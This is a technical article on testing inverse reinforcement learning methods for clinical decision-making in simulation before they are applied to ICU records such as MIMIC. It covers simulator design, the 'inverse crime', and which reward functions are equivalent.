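# Testing learned reward functions in simulation before applying them to clinical data

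## What is a learned reward function, and why can it not be checked directly on patient records?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from decisions. Given a record of what an expert did in many situations, it produces a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each step so that the expert's behaviour earns a high total. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function that somebody has written and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. In medicine the experts are clinicians, and researchers interpret the learned reward function as describing what the clinicians were trying to achieve and how they weighed one aim against another.

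Patient records don't contain the clinicians' actual reward function, so researchers can't compare the learned reward with it. They therefore often test an IRL method in a simulator, where they set the reward themselves, before applying it to real patient records.

### Low blood pressure as a decision problem

Treating low blood pressure (hypotension) in intensive care is a convenient example that IRL researchers have used several times. Clinicians raise the pressure mainly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Fluid can accumulate in the lungs, and a high vasopressor dose carries a risk of shock. The evidence conflicts on how to balance the two treatments. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) contrasts one group's advice to start norepinephrine, a vasopressor,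 early and aggressively with another's advice to give fluids first.

The usual formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. Its parts are:

- the state $s$, from a set $S$: the patient's condition at one time step, for example blood pressure, heart rate, urine output and lactate;
- the action $a$, from a set $A$: the treatment in that step, in the simplest version nothing, fluids, a vasopressor, or both;
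- the dynamics $T(s' \mid s, a)$: the probability that a patient in state $s$ who receives treatment $a$ will be in state $s'$ at the next step;
- the reward function $R(s, a)$: the number that the step earns;
- the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and treatment, so $s$ has to include anything in the patient's history that still affects what happens next.

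A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each treatment in each state. Its expected total reward is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the average runs over all the courses that a patient's illness might take under that policy. An optimal policy is one with the highest total. In *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021), the discount factor is 0.98. With hourly steps, a reward one day ahead would then carry about 62% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward three days ahead about 23%.

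Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is 1 point for each hour in which mean arterial pressure stays at or above 65 mmHg, minus 0.3 points for each hour on a vasopressor. The 0.3 represents a clinical judgement about when the drug is worth giving. Ignoring later effects, it is worth giving if it raises the chance of adequate pressure in that hour by more than 30 percentage points. With a penalty of 1.5, no improvement within the hour could justify it. IRL is an attempt to infer such numbers from what clinicians did.

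### Two ways to infer a reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R = w \cdot \phi$. In the toy example the features are adequate pressure and vasopressor use, and the weights are 1 and −0.3. They define a policy's feature expectations,

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \phi(s_t)\Big],$$

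as the discounted amount of each feature that the policy accumulates, which makes its total reward simply $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. (They write the features as functions of the state alone, and remark that including the action causes no extra difficulty.) Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin falls below a small tolerance.

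In the toy example, if the clinicians' patients accumulate on average 30 discounted hours of adequate pressure and 12 of vasopressor, the clinicians' total is 30 − 0.3 × 12 = 26.4. Any other policy with the same two averages also totals 26.4, and it would match the clinicians' total under any other weights too. Abbeel and Ng can therefore guarantee performance close to the expert's without finding $w$. They state that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

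Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, puts the matching on a probabilistic footing. Many patterns of behaviour share the expert's feature expectations, and the method selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that assumes least beyond the match itself. What results is a model of an expert who usually picks good treatments and sometimes does not. In the version that Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) use in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the probability of treatment $a$ in state $s$ is

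$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\tau)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is, roughly, the total reward to expect after giving treatment $a$ now and continuing in the same way, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the clinician favours the better option. At $\tau = 1$, a clinician chooses a treatment about 2.7 times as often as the alternative if its $Q$ is one point higher, and about 7.4 times as often if its $Q$ is two points higher. The method searches for the reward that makes the recorded decisions most probable.

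Inferring a reward function from recorded decisions needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how a reward leads to decisions. An expert who always takes the best action and one who errs at random would leave different records under the same reward, so the choice of behaviour model affects the inferred reward.

### What researchers want clinicians' rewards for

One purpose of learning a reward is to describe practice. Clinicians' stated aims are often incomplete, and *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) gives checking whether they match clinicians' real goals as one motive for learning rewards. A learned reward can also be used to audit clinicians. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) learned a reward from the records of 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis, then used it to grade the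 same clinicians. They measured the shortfall of each decision by subtracting the reward expected in the next state after the chosen treatment from the reward expected after the best available treatment. In their main analysis, they then dropped the half of the patient courses with the largest shortfalls and learned the reward again from the rest. Because the reward is learned from the same decisions it is used to grade, an error in it leads to an error about which clinicians fell short.

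A second purpose is to build a program that imitates clinicians' decisions. Supervised learning can copy those decisions directly, without a reward. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020) argue for learning a reward instead, because goals should carry over to unfamiliar situations better than rules such as "if the pressure is low, give a vasopressor".

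The third is to supply the goal for a new treatment policy, perhaps one better than current practice. According to Chadi and Mousannif (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications*, most healthcare uses of IRL are a step towards this. Learning the reward is attractive because hand-written rewards go wrong in ways their designers do not foresee. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe a sepsis study whose reward penalised high scores on an organ failure scale. The resulting policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. The reward was only partly to blame, because the records contained no untreated severe cases from which the program could have learned the effects of withholding treatment.

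These purposes call for different tests. An auditor needs the reward itself to be correct, including the relative sizes of its weights, but many different rewards can explain the same decisions. Someone building an imitator only needs the program to predict what clinicians do with patients outside its training data, a check called action matching. Testing a reward as a treatment goal means asking how patients would fare, by the true reward, under a policy optimised for the learned one, and that policy may pick treatments that clinicians seldom gave. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee would therefore be useful for building an imitator but not for an audit. Chadi and Mousannif advise using IRL on its own in medicine, to tell clinicians which variables matter, because an unproven policy could harm patients. Their advice is sensible for safety, but this use depends most on the learned reward being correct.

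### The batch setting and the MIMIC records

Classic IRL algorithms assume that the researcher can try out a candidate policy or already knows the dynamics. Abbeel and Ng's procedure needs one or the other in every round to work out the feature expectations of each new policy. In a driving simulation, the researcher can estimate them by running the policy. With patients, trial and error is often unethical and costly, as Liu, Ngiam and Feng (2019) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support*. Clinical researchers therefore work in the batch setting, where they learn from a fixed set of records and cannot try further treatments. *Learning "What-if" Explanations* (2020) gives electronic health records as the standard case.

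In the batch setting, the dynamics have to be estimated from the same records as the reward. To simulate the effect of a treatment, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez find the most similar patient states in which clinicians gave it, and use the state that followed one of them. If they find too few, they widen the search or use states from a neighbouring treatment. The learned reward therefore depends partly on an estimate of what would have happened to patients if they had been treated differently.

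The records in most of these studies come from MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a public collection of anonymised data from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It holds time-stamped vital signs, laboratory results, medications and demographic details. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used MIMIC-III data from 2001 to 2012, and Bovenzi and colleagues used MIMIC-IV data from 2008 to 2019. Both versions come from the same hospital and overlap by several years, so finding the same result in both is a weak form of replication.

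MIMIC does not come divided into states and actions. Researchers make that division, and for the same condition they have made it quite differently:

| Study | Records | Patients or stays | State | Treatments distinguished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez | MIMIC-III | 16,502 patients | 18 measurements every 30 minutes, plus fixed patient details | 25 (five levels of vasopressor by five of fluid) |
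| Zhang and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 15,653 stays | 123 variables every hour, reduced to 19 regions where clinicians disagree | 4 |
| Bovenzi and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | 4,488 patients | one of 200 clusters of vital signs and laboratory values | 4 |
| Benac and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | 1,684 admissions | 14 clinical variables every hour, plus the time | 4 |

The division limits what a learned reward can represent. With four treatments and no record of dose in the state, no reward can score a low vasopressor dose above a high one, although Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez list a preference for lower doses among the things intensivists care about.

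### Why the true reward is missing

For a given hour of a stay, MIMIC can provide the patient's blood pressure, the treatment, the blood pressure an hour later, and whether the patient ultimately survived. Nobody recorded the value that the clinician placed on that hour, and the clinician probably never had a number in mind.

Asking clinicians would not reveal the full reward function. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez expect that an intensivist explaining a vasopressor dose will mention raising the blood pressure but not keeping the dose low, because people omit what seems obvious to them. Similarly, Abbeel and Ng admit that they can drive competently but cannot write down the reward weights for driving.

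The outcome cannot stand in for the reward either. Riachi and colleagues describe the common choice of +100 for survival and −100 for death, which leaves out aims such as a shorter stay. It also measures what happened to the patient, and a patient can die even when the clinician chose well. Bovenzi and colleagues add that hospitals do not assign patients to clinicians at random, so outcomes alone cannot separate good decisions from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues wrote three rewards for the single aim of managing hypotension, one based on arterial pressure, one on the estimated probability of death and one on final survival. The three resulting policies were largely alike but differed in places. For one group of patients with borderline pressure, the pressure reward led to a vasopressor, which the clinicians also favoured, while the other two led to no treatment. The records cannot show whether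 the clinicians favoured it because they were pursuing blood pressure for its own sake or for reasons that none of the three rewards contains.

In a simulator, the true reward is known because the experimenter specified it. For example, Benac and colleagues use a cancer simulator whose monthly reward is the reduction in tumour diameter minus a penalty proportional to the drug concentration, with an extra term in the last month for the overall reduction. An experimenter can generate decisions from an expert policy that optimises such a reward, give only those decisions to an IRL method, and compare the learned reward with the true formula. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez did this on two toy tasks, navigating a grid and rocking a car out of a valley, because the true reward is "unavailable in the clinical setting". On the car task, their method recovered a reward very close to the true one. For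 the MIMIC-III patients, they had no true formula to compare with, and they asked a practising intensivist to judge the result.

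## How is a test with a known reward built?

Chan, Bica and colleagues (2021), in *The Medkit-Learn(ing) Environment*, describe how to test an IRL method against a known reward in their own software, which generates artificial patient records. The steps are much the same in any simulator:

1. Choose a simulator, which fixes the patient states, the treatments and the dynamics.
2. Set the true reward.
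3. Find an expert policy for that reward, by exact calculation if the simulator is small enough and by training if it is not.
4. Run the expert on simulated patients and record the states and treatments as demonstrations.
5. Delete the reward from the records and run the IRL method on what remains.
6. Compare the learned reward with the true one, or compare the treatment policies that the two rewards lead to.
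7. Repeat with new random seeds, new demonstrations and other true rewards.

### From a reward to a set of demonstrations

Oberst and Sontag wrote a small simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). They were studying off-policy evaluation, which estimates from existing records how a different treatment policy would have performed, but they generated their data the way an IRL test requires.

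The simulated patients have four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), each at a discrete level such as low, normal or high. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. At every step the clinician can switch antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation on or off, which gives eight combinations. A patient is discharged once all four vital signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and dies if three or more vital signs are abnormal at once. The reward is +1 for discharge and −1 for death.

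Oberst and Sontag computed the expert by policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it until no change helps. This expert knew the true dynamics and each patient's diabetes status. To add variation, they made it take a random alternative treatment 5% of the time. They ran it on 1,000 patients for at most 20 steps each, then removed glucose and diabetes status from the records. A researcher would only need to delete the rewards as well to turn these records into an IRL test.

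A reward with only two outcomes contains no trade-off between treatments, so a researcher might want to add one. Suppose the true reward also subtracts 0.05 for each step on a ventilator. Discharge and death are 2 points apart, so a step of ventilation raises the expected reward if it shifts more than 2.5 percentage points of probability from death to discharge. However, this penalty might barely change the demonstrations. Patients cannot go home while treatment continues, and the simulation stops after 20 steps, so the expert already has a reason to end ventilation early. If the expert behaves the same with and without the penalty, no IRL method could recover the penalty from its decisions, so this is worth checking.

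In larger simulators, the expert policy often has to be trained, and it can fall well short of the optimum. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) ran five standard reinforcement learning algorithms in a simulator where the best possible policy saves 88% of patients. After 500,000 simulated patients each, the algorithms saved between 79% and 86%, while a policy that picks treatments at random saves 78%. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) compared twelve algorithms in a chemotherapy simulator and found a wider spread, with average total rewards from 90 to 371. If a researcher used one of the weaker policies as the expert, the IRL method would learn from demonstrations that score poorly on the true reward. A test report should therefore state how much true reward the expert earned.

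Oberst and Sontag first estimated their uncertainty by resampling a single set of 1,000 patient courses. When they instead repeated the whole process 100 times with newly simulated patients, the intervals were wider. An IRL test that changes the method's random seed but reuses one set of demonstrations will understate the uncertainty in the same way. Changing the true reward guards against a different error, because a method that pulls every weight towards zero will look accurate if most of the true weights are small.

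### Where the simulators come from

Researchers write some clinical simulators from medical knowledge and fit others to patient records. The table includes one of the newest, a ventilator environment from *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings* (Chang and Kuo, 2026).

| Simulator | Source of the dynamics | Patient state | Treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written sepsis simulator | probabilities its authors chose | four vital signs, diabetes status, treatments already running | antibiotics, vasopressor and ventilation, each on or off |
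| Chemotherapy model | differential equations | tumour, normal and immune cells, drug concentration | drug dose every six hours |
| Radiotherapy and chemotherapy model | differential equations, with values from mouse and human studies | tumour and immune cells at two sites, drug concentration, irradiated cells | radiation dose and drug dose |
| Diabetes model | differential equations | glucose, insulin, food in the stomach and gut | insulin pump rate every five minutes |
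| ICU-Sepsis | counts from MIMIC-III | one of 716 states | 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose |
| Medkit-Learn | models fitted to ward and intensive-care records | the patient's whole history | depends on the setting |
| Ventilator environment | similar patient-hours in MIMIC-IV | heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation over three hours, recent settings, age, sex | oxygen fraction and ventilator breathing rate |

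### Simulators written from medical knowledge

Oberst and Sontag based their simulator's probabilities on their own experience, according to Luo. In a patient without diabetes, a vasopressor raises low blood pressure to normal with probability 0.7. In a diabetic patient, it raises low blood pressure to normal with probability 0.5 and to high with probability 0.4. The simulator has 1,440 states, few enough to compute the optimal policy exactly. It has no fluids or doses, so it cannot be used to study how to balance fluids against vasopressors.

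Tumour models use differential equations. In Luo's chemotherapy simulator, the number of tumour cells $T$ changes according to

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = r_1 T(1 - b_1 T) - c_2 I T - c_3 T N - a_2 (1 - e^{-B})\,T.$$

The first term is growth that slows as the tumour gets larger. The others are losses to immune cells $I$, to competition with normal cells $N$, and to the drug, whose concentration in the blood is $B$. Similar equations govern $N$, $I$ and $B$. The reward at each step is

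$$r(t) = \frac{N(t)}{N(0)} - \frac{T(t)}{T(0)} + I(t) - u(t),$$

where $u$ is the dose. It favours healthy and immune cells and penalises tumour cells and drug use. Luo's other tumour model adds radiotherapy and the spread of cancer to a second site. Its reward pays for shrinking the tumours, with a bonus of 100 for eliminating both and a penalty of 100 if either grows beyond $10^{11}$ cells.

The diabetes simulator follows food from the stomach through the gut into the blood, and insulin from the pump to the tissues and liver. Each simulated day has 288 steps. Luo's version has thirty virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults), each with different parameters.

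Equations specify what happens after any dose, including doses that no clinician would give. This helps when testing a learned reward as a treatment goal, because a policy that optimises a wrong reward may choose those doses. But the equations usually lack the disorder of real records. Luo lists measurement noise, differences between patients and missing values as common omissions, and measures their effect by adding them to the simulators. On the sepsis simulator, one of the better algorithms averaged 0.17 in the original version, 0.15 with patient differences, 0.09 when noise was also added, and −0.12 when values were also missing. Chan and colleagues argue more broadly that the simplifications in hand-written simulators are often unrealistic and that results are unlikely to carry over to more complicated settings.

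### Simulators fitted to patient records

Choudhary and colleagues built ICU-Sepsis from about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and grouped similar blocks into states. The probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after treatment $a$ is then a simple proportion,

$$p(s, a, s') = \frac{C(s, a, s')}{C(s, a)},$$

where $C(s,a)$ counts how often clinicians gave treatment $a$ in state $s$, and $C(s,a,s')$ counts how often $s'$ followed.

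The simulator uses this proportion only where clinicians had given the treatment at least 20 times in that state. For rarer treatments, it uses the average effect of the more common ones. In the simulator, a dangerous treatment that clinicians avoid therefore does no more harm than an average one. This is why choosing treatments at random saves 78% of simulated patients, the same share as the policy estimated from the clinicians' own decisions.

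If an IRL test in ICU-Sepsis uses survival as the true reward, an uninformative learned reward that gives every step the same number could lead to a random policy that still earns 89% of the maximum. Survival under the resulting policy would therefore be a poor way to tell a good learned reward from a useless one. The simulator also matches the records imperfectly, since simulated stays under the estimated clinician policy last about 37 hours on average, compared with 53 hours in the data. Choudhary and colleagues offer ICU-Sepsis only as a benchmark for algorithms and warn against drawing medical conclusions from it.

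Chan and colleagues fitted two separate models for Medkit-Learn, one of how patients change and one of how clinicians act, so a researcher can replace the clinician model without changing the patient model. The researcher can also adjust how consistently the built-in clinicians choose, how far back in the patient's history they look, and how much they differ from one another. None of the built-in clinician models comes with a reward, so to test IRL, the researcher has to train an expert on a reward of their own. Chan and colleagues suggest using Q-learning, a standard training algorithm. However, the simulated patients respond to their whole history, so an expert trained to act only on the latest measurements may not be optimal.

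Chang and Kuo's ventilator environment takes a patient's last three hours and finds the 100 most similar moments in the MIMIC-IV training data. It keeps those in which clinicians chose the ventilator settings being tested, and uses the changes that followed to set the probabilities for the next hour. A clinician can trace any simulated outcome back to the real cases behind it, which is harder with a neural network. If none of the 100 cases has the same settings, the environment flags the choice as anomalous, subtracts 10 points and ends the simulation. This avoids made-up effects for unfamiliar treatments, but it also means the environment can't simulate what those treatments would do.

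Chang and Kuo also wrote five versions of the reward, which differ, for example, in whether they penalize abrupt changes of settings. They used these versions to compare treatment algorithms, but an IRL researcher could treat each one as a true reward for the same patients.

Fitted simulators also reproduce the biases of the records. If clinicians gave vasopressors to patients who were sicker than their measurements showed, the fitted dynamics will make vasopressors look harmful. The drug then does cause harm in the simulator, so the expert is right to avoid it there. The test of the IRL method is still fair, but the expert's decisions may differ greatly from a clinician's.

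### Choices that make a test easy or hard

A method can recover the true reward exactly only if that reward belongs to the class the method searches. Many methods search among weighted sums of features. Luo's diabetes reward includes a term that peaks at a glucose level of about 112 mg/dL and falls on both sides. A method that gives glucose a single weight cannot represent this term, however much data it has, because it can only treat higher glucose as always better or always worse. The chemotherapy reward is a sum of four simple terms, but Luo hides one of its quantities, the number of normal cells, from the treating program because clinicians could not readily measure it. An IRL method with the same observations would have to explain the expert's decisions without that quantity.

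How the expert makes mistakes matters as much as the form of the reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) assumes, as maximum-entropy IRL does, that the expert's choices follow the exponential formula exactly, so small mistakes are common and large ones are rare. A researcher who generates demonstrations with the same formula guarantees that this assumption holds.

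Oberst and Sontag's expert instead makes every mistake equally often. It picks the best of eight combinations 95% of the time and each of the other seven about 0.7% of the time, a ratio of 133 to 1. Under maximum-entropy IRL with a temperature of 1, this ratio implies that the best combination is worth $\ln 133 \approx 4.9$ points more than every alternative. Since total rewards in this simulator lie between −1 and +1, the real difference can never exceed 2 points. A different temperature could shrink the implied differences, but they would remain equal. An unnecessary step of ventilation may do little harm, while withholding antibiotics may kill the patient. Because this expert makes both mistakes equally often, their frequencies don't show which one is worse.

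Giving the method the true dynamics removes another large source of error. Oberst and Sontag estimated the dynamics from their 1,000 patient courses and computed the best policy under that estimate. With every variable visible, the estimated dynamics predicted an average reward of 0.58 for the policy, but it earned −0.19 in the simulator, where the original expert earned 0.31. With glucose and diabetes hidden, the prediction rose to 0.81 and the actual result fell to −0.27. The uncertainty ranges of the two actual results overlap heavily, so the shortage of data probably caused much of the loss, although Oberst and Sontag say they cannot separate the causes. An IRL method that estimates the dynamics faces the same difficulty, and it also lacks the rewards that Oberst and Sontag had in their data.

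A thousand demonstrations, each following one patient for at most 20 steps, contain no more than 20,000 decisions, about 1,000 of which depart from the expert's preferred treatment. The simulator has roughly 10,000 combinations of a state and a treatment that the expert does not prefer, so about nine in ten of them will never appear in the records. At the other extreme, Hao and colleagues treat the expert's policy as known in their main analysis, which is equivalent to having unlimited demonstrations, and cover learning it from data in an appendix. The MIMIC cohorts described earlier ranged from 1,684 admissions to 16,502 patients, so a test with a similar number of simulated patients would be the most informative about clinical use.

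Finally, the researcher can add features that play no part in the true reward and see whether the method gives them a weight near zero. Unrelated random numbers are an easy test, because with enough data they do not predict the expert's choices. Features correlated with something in the reward are a harder test. In Oberst and Sontag's simulator, antibiotics lower both high heart rate and high blood pressure. If the true reward depended only on blood pressure, an expert who prescribed antibiotics would usually improve both, and a method could easily credit part of the reward to heart rate. Such features matter most for auditing, where a reader will take a weight on heart rate as evidence that clinicians were trying to control it.

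### The inverse crime

Researchers who study inverse problems, which involve inferring causes from measurements, such as the shape of an object from the waves it scatters, also test their methods on artificial data first. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) defines its title as using the same model, or nearly the same, both to generate the artificial data and to invert them. The expression comes from a textbook by Colton and Kress, who warned that such inversions are trivial and that the two models should have "no connection".

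*Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020), a paper on inferring asteroid shapes, warns that the inverse crime (using the same model to simulate data and to analyse them) leads to overconfident results. It adds that changing only the resolution between the two models is not enough, because the random noise and the physical assumptions must also differ.

An IRL test commits the inverse crime completely when the method is given everything used to generate the demonstrations except the reward weights. Suppose the researcher sets a reward that is a weighted sum of five features, computes the expert's policy from the simulator's dynamics with the exponential formula at temperature 1, and then gives the method the same features, dynamics and formula. The method only has to find five numbers in an equation that is guaranteed to hold. Success would show that the program works and that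 there were enough demonstrations to determine the weights, but not how the method would perform on clinicians' decisions, which aren't guaranteed to follow the formula.

The overlap can also be harder to notice. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's method for the MIMIC-III patients predicts a treatment's effect from the most similar recorded cases, which is close to how Chang and Kuo's environment generates its patients. Testing the method in that environment would favour it, even if the researcher never gave the method the simulator's dynamics. Similarly, grouping patients into 200 states for the method and 716 for the simulator still leaves the test too easy if the expert's mistakes follow the method's own formula.

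Researchers have defended same-model tests on several grounds. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) uses one model to generate all its data but argues that this is not an inverse crime, because the inversion method learns from examples and is never given the model. In a batch IRL test, this defence would apply to the dynamics, which the method has to estimate from the demonstrations, but not to the behaviour model, which the method assumes in advance.

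*Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) concedes that its tests might count as an inverse crime, but argues that changing the model would affect all the competing options alike and so wouldn't change their ranking. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the blur in their test images. The argument is weaker in IRL because competing methods often assume different behaviour models. For example, demonstrations generated from the exponential formula would favour maximum-entropy IRL over a method that assumes a perfect expert.

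Wirgin defends the crime itself, on the ground that it can reveal when a problem has several answers. His example is a flat mirror whose position $\varphi$ has to be inferred from a reflected wave. Even with exactly the right model, the solutions are

$$\varepsilon = \varphi + \frac{n\pi}{k}, \qquad n = 0, \pm 1, \pm 2, \ldots,$$

where $k$ depends on the wave's frequency. The true position is only one of infinitely many that fit. A second measurement at another frequency can settle the matter, because only the true position fits both.

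The same check works in IRL. A method may have the right features, dynamics and behaviour model and still return different rewards from different starting points. If those rewards all fit the demonstrations equally well, the demonstrations do not determine the reward. Demonstrations from a second simulated ward, where patients respond differently to treatment, could rule out some of these rewards.

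Wirgin also shows that inverting data with the wrong model can give a unique but incorrect answer. If the data come from a quadratic model with coefficients $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the researcher inverts them with a linear model, the only solution is $\varepsilon = \varphi + (a_2/a_1)\varphi^2$, where $\varphi$ is the true value. With $a_2/a_1 = 0.5$ and a true value of 0.4, the result is 0.48, which is 20% too high. A simple reward class can likewise produce one stable answer that differs from the truth, and its stability would not reveal the error.

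It makes sense to run both kinds of test, starting with the easy one. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on a technique that maps the inside of the body from electrical measurements, treats noise-free recovery with the same model as a basic check of the program and recommends an independent model for later tests. Tests can also increase the mismatch gradually. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains a method on simulated wave data from one numerical scheme and tests it on data from two coarser ones, which change the measurements by up to 10%.

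To test IRL, a researcher could start with an expert who fits the method's assumptions exactly, then switch to one who makes random mistakes, then withhold the dynamics, and then hide a variable such as diabetes status. Changing one thing at a time lets the researcher see which assumption the method depends on most.

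## When do two reward functions count as the same?

The experimenter has to compare the reward an IRL method produces with the true one, but subtracting one from the other can give the wrong answer. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large positive constant changes its values a great deal but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If a reward's values are very small, reversing all their signs hardly changes them but reverses the ranking.

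### A patient who is either stable or unstable

Suppose a patient is either stable or unstable at each step, and the clinician either treats or waits. Whatever the current state, the next state is stable with probability 0.8 if the clinician treats and 0.2 if the clinician waits. The discount factor is 0.9. The experimenter sets reward A as the true reward, which gives 1 point if the next state is stable and subtracts 0.2 points for treating.

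Two IRL methods return rewards B and C, respectively. Reward B is A plus 0.9 times the potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current state, where the potential is 2 for a stable state and 0 for an unstable one. Reward C is A with a treatment cost of 1.5 instead of 0.2.

| Current state | Decision | Next state | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stable | treat | stable | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
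| stable | treat | unstable | −0.2 | −2.2 | −1.5 |
| stable | wait | stable | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| stable | wait | unstable | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| unstable | treat | stable | 0.8 | 2.6 | −0.5 |
| unstable | treat | unstable | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| unstable | wait | stable | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |
| unstable | wait | unstable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B differs from A by an average of 1.0 points over the eight rows and C by an average of 0.65, so C would look closer to A in a direct comparison.

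Yet C leads to the wrong choice. Under A, treating earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points per step and waiting earns 0.2, whatever the current state. Always treating therefore earns 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 in total, and always waiting earns 2. Under C, treating earns 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7 per step, so waiting is better, with a total of 2 against −7 for treating. Under B, always treating earns 4 if the patient starts stable and 6 if the patient starts unstable, while always waiting earns 0 and 2. Treating is therefore better under B by 4 points, the same margin as under A.

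Reward B could still mislead an auditor. Its highest possible total is greater for an unstable patient than for a stable one, so someone reading it at face value might conclude that clinicians prefer their patients to be unstable. An auditor who graded single decisions by their immediate reward would deduct 1.48 points for waiting under B and 0.4 under A. If the auditor also counted later rewards, the deduction for a single decision to wait would be 0.4 points under both.

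### Changes that preserve the best policy

Four kinds of change to a reward $R(s,a,s')$, which may depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on the current state and treatment, leave the best policy as it was:

- positive scaling: $R' = cR$, with $c > 0$;
- adding a constant: $R' = R + k$;
- potential shaping: $R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state;
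- redistribution over next states: any change that keeps the average $\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}[R(s,a,s')]$ the same for every state and treatment.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential shaping as a way to speed up training. The proof that it is harmless is short. Over a patient's whole course, the added terms sum to

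$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. Every policy's total from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, whatever treatments it gives, and the ranking stays the same. In the example, B's totals are 2 points below A's when the patient starts stable and equal to A's when the patient starts unstable. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, derives the result from the equation for $Q$ and adds that a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

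Without the subtracted term, the added reward can change which policy is best. Klassen recalls an experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away, so it rode in circles. Similarly, if the experimenter in the example adds 2 points to A for every recovery from unstable to stable but subtracts nothing for the reverse, the best policy is to stop treating stable patients so that they relapse and can recover again. Starting from an unstable patient, this policy earns about 12.6 points, while always treating earns about 10.5.

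Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the process never ends. In Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, stays do end, so a constant bonus per step would reward keeping patients in hospital. Similarly, shaping is safe only if the potential is zero in any state that ends the stay.

According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, scaling and shaping are the only safe changes to a reward function if nothing more is known about the dynamics. If the dynamics are fixed and known, redistribution is also safe. Redistribution changes the rewards for individual results but keeps the average reward for each action in a given state the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) define it formally in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For example, reward A pays 0.8 or −0.2 after treatment, depending on the result. Reward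 D has the same averages as reward A, but it pays 0.6 after treatment and 0.2 after waiting, whatever the result.

*STARC* uses the result that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if scaling, shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. Having the same best policy is a weaker condition. For example, if three treatments get rewards of 3, 2 and 1 under one function and 3, 1 and 2 under another, the best treatment is the same but the second best is different. Such differences matter when a training algorithm fails to find the best policy, as all five did in ICU-Sepsis, because training on the two functions may then produce different policies.

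### What an expert's decisions can reveal

Which reward functions a researcher can tell apart depends on the behaviour model. A perfect expert reveals the least. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) observe in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a constant reward fits any such expert, since it makes every treatment optimal. A researcher can exclude the constant reward by assuming that the expert uses all the best treatments when several tie. Skalse and Farrugia-Roberts's group prove that even then, unlimited demonstrations reveal only which treatments are best in each state. In the example, a perfect clinician treats every patient whenever the cost of treatment is below 0.6, so the records would look the same for a cost of 0.2, a cost of 0.5, or a clinician who enjoys treating.

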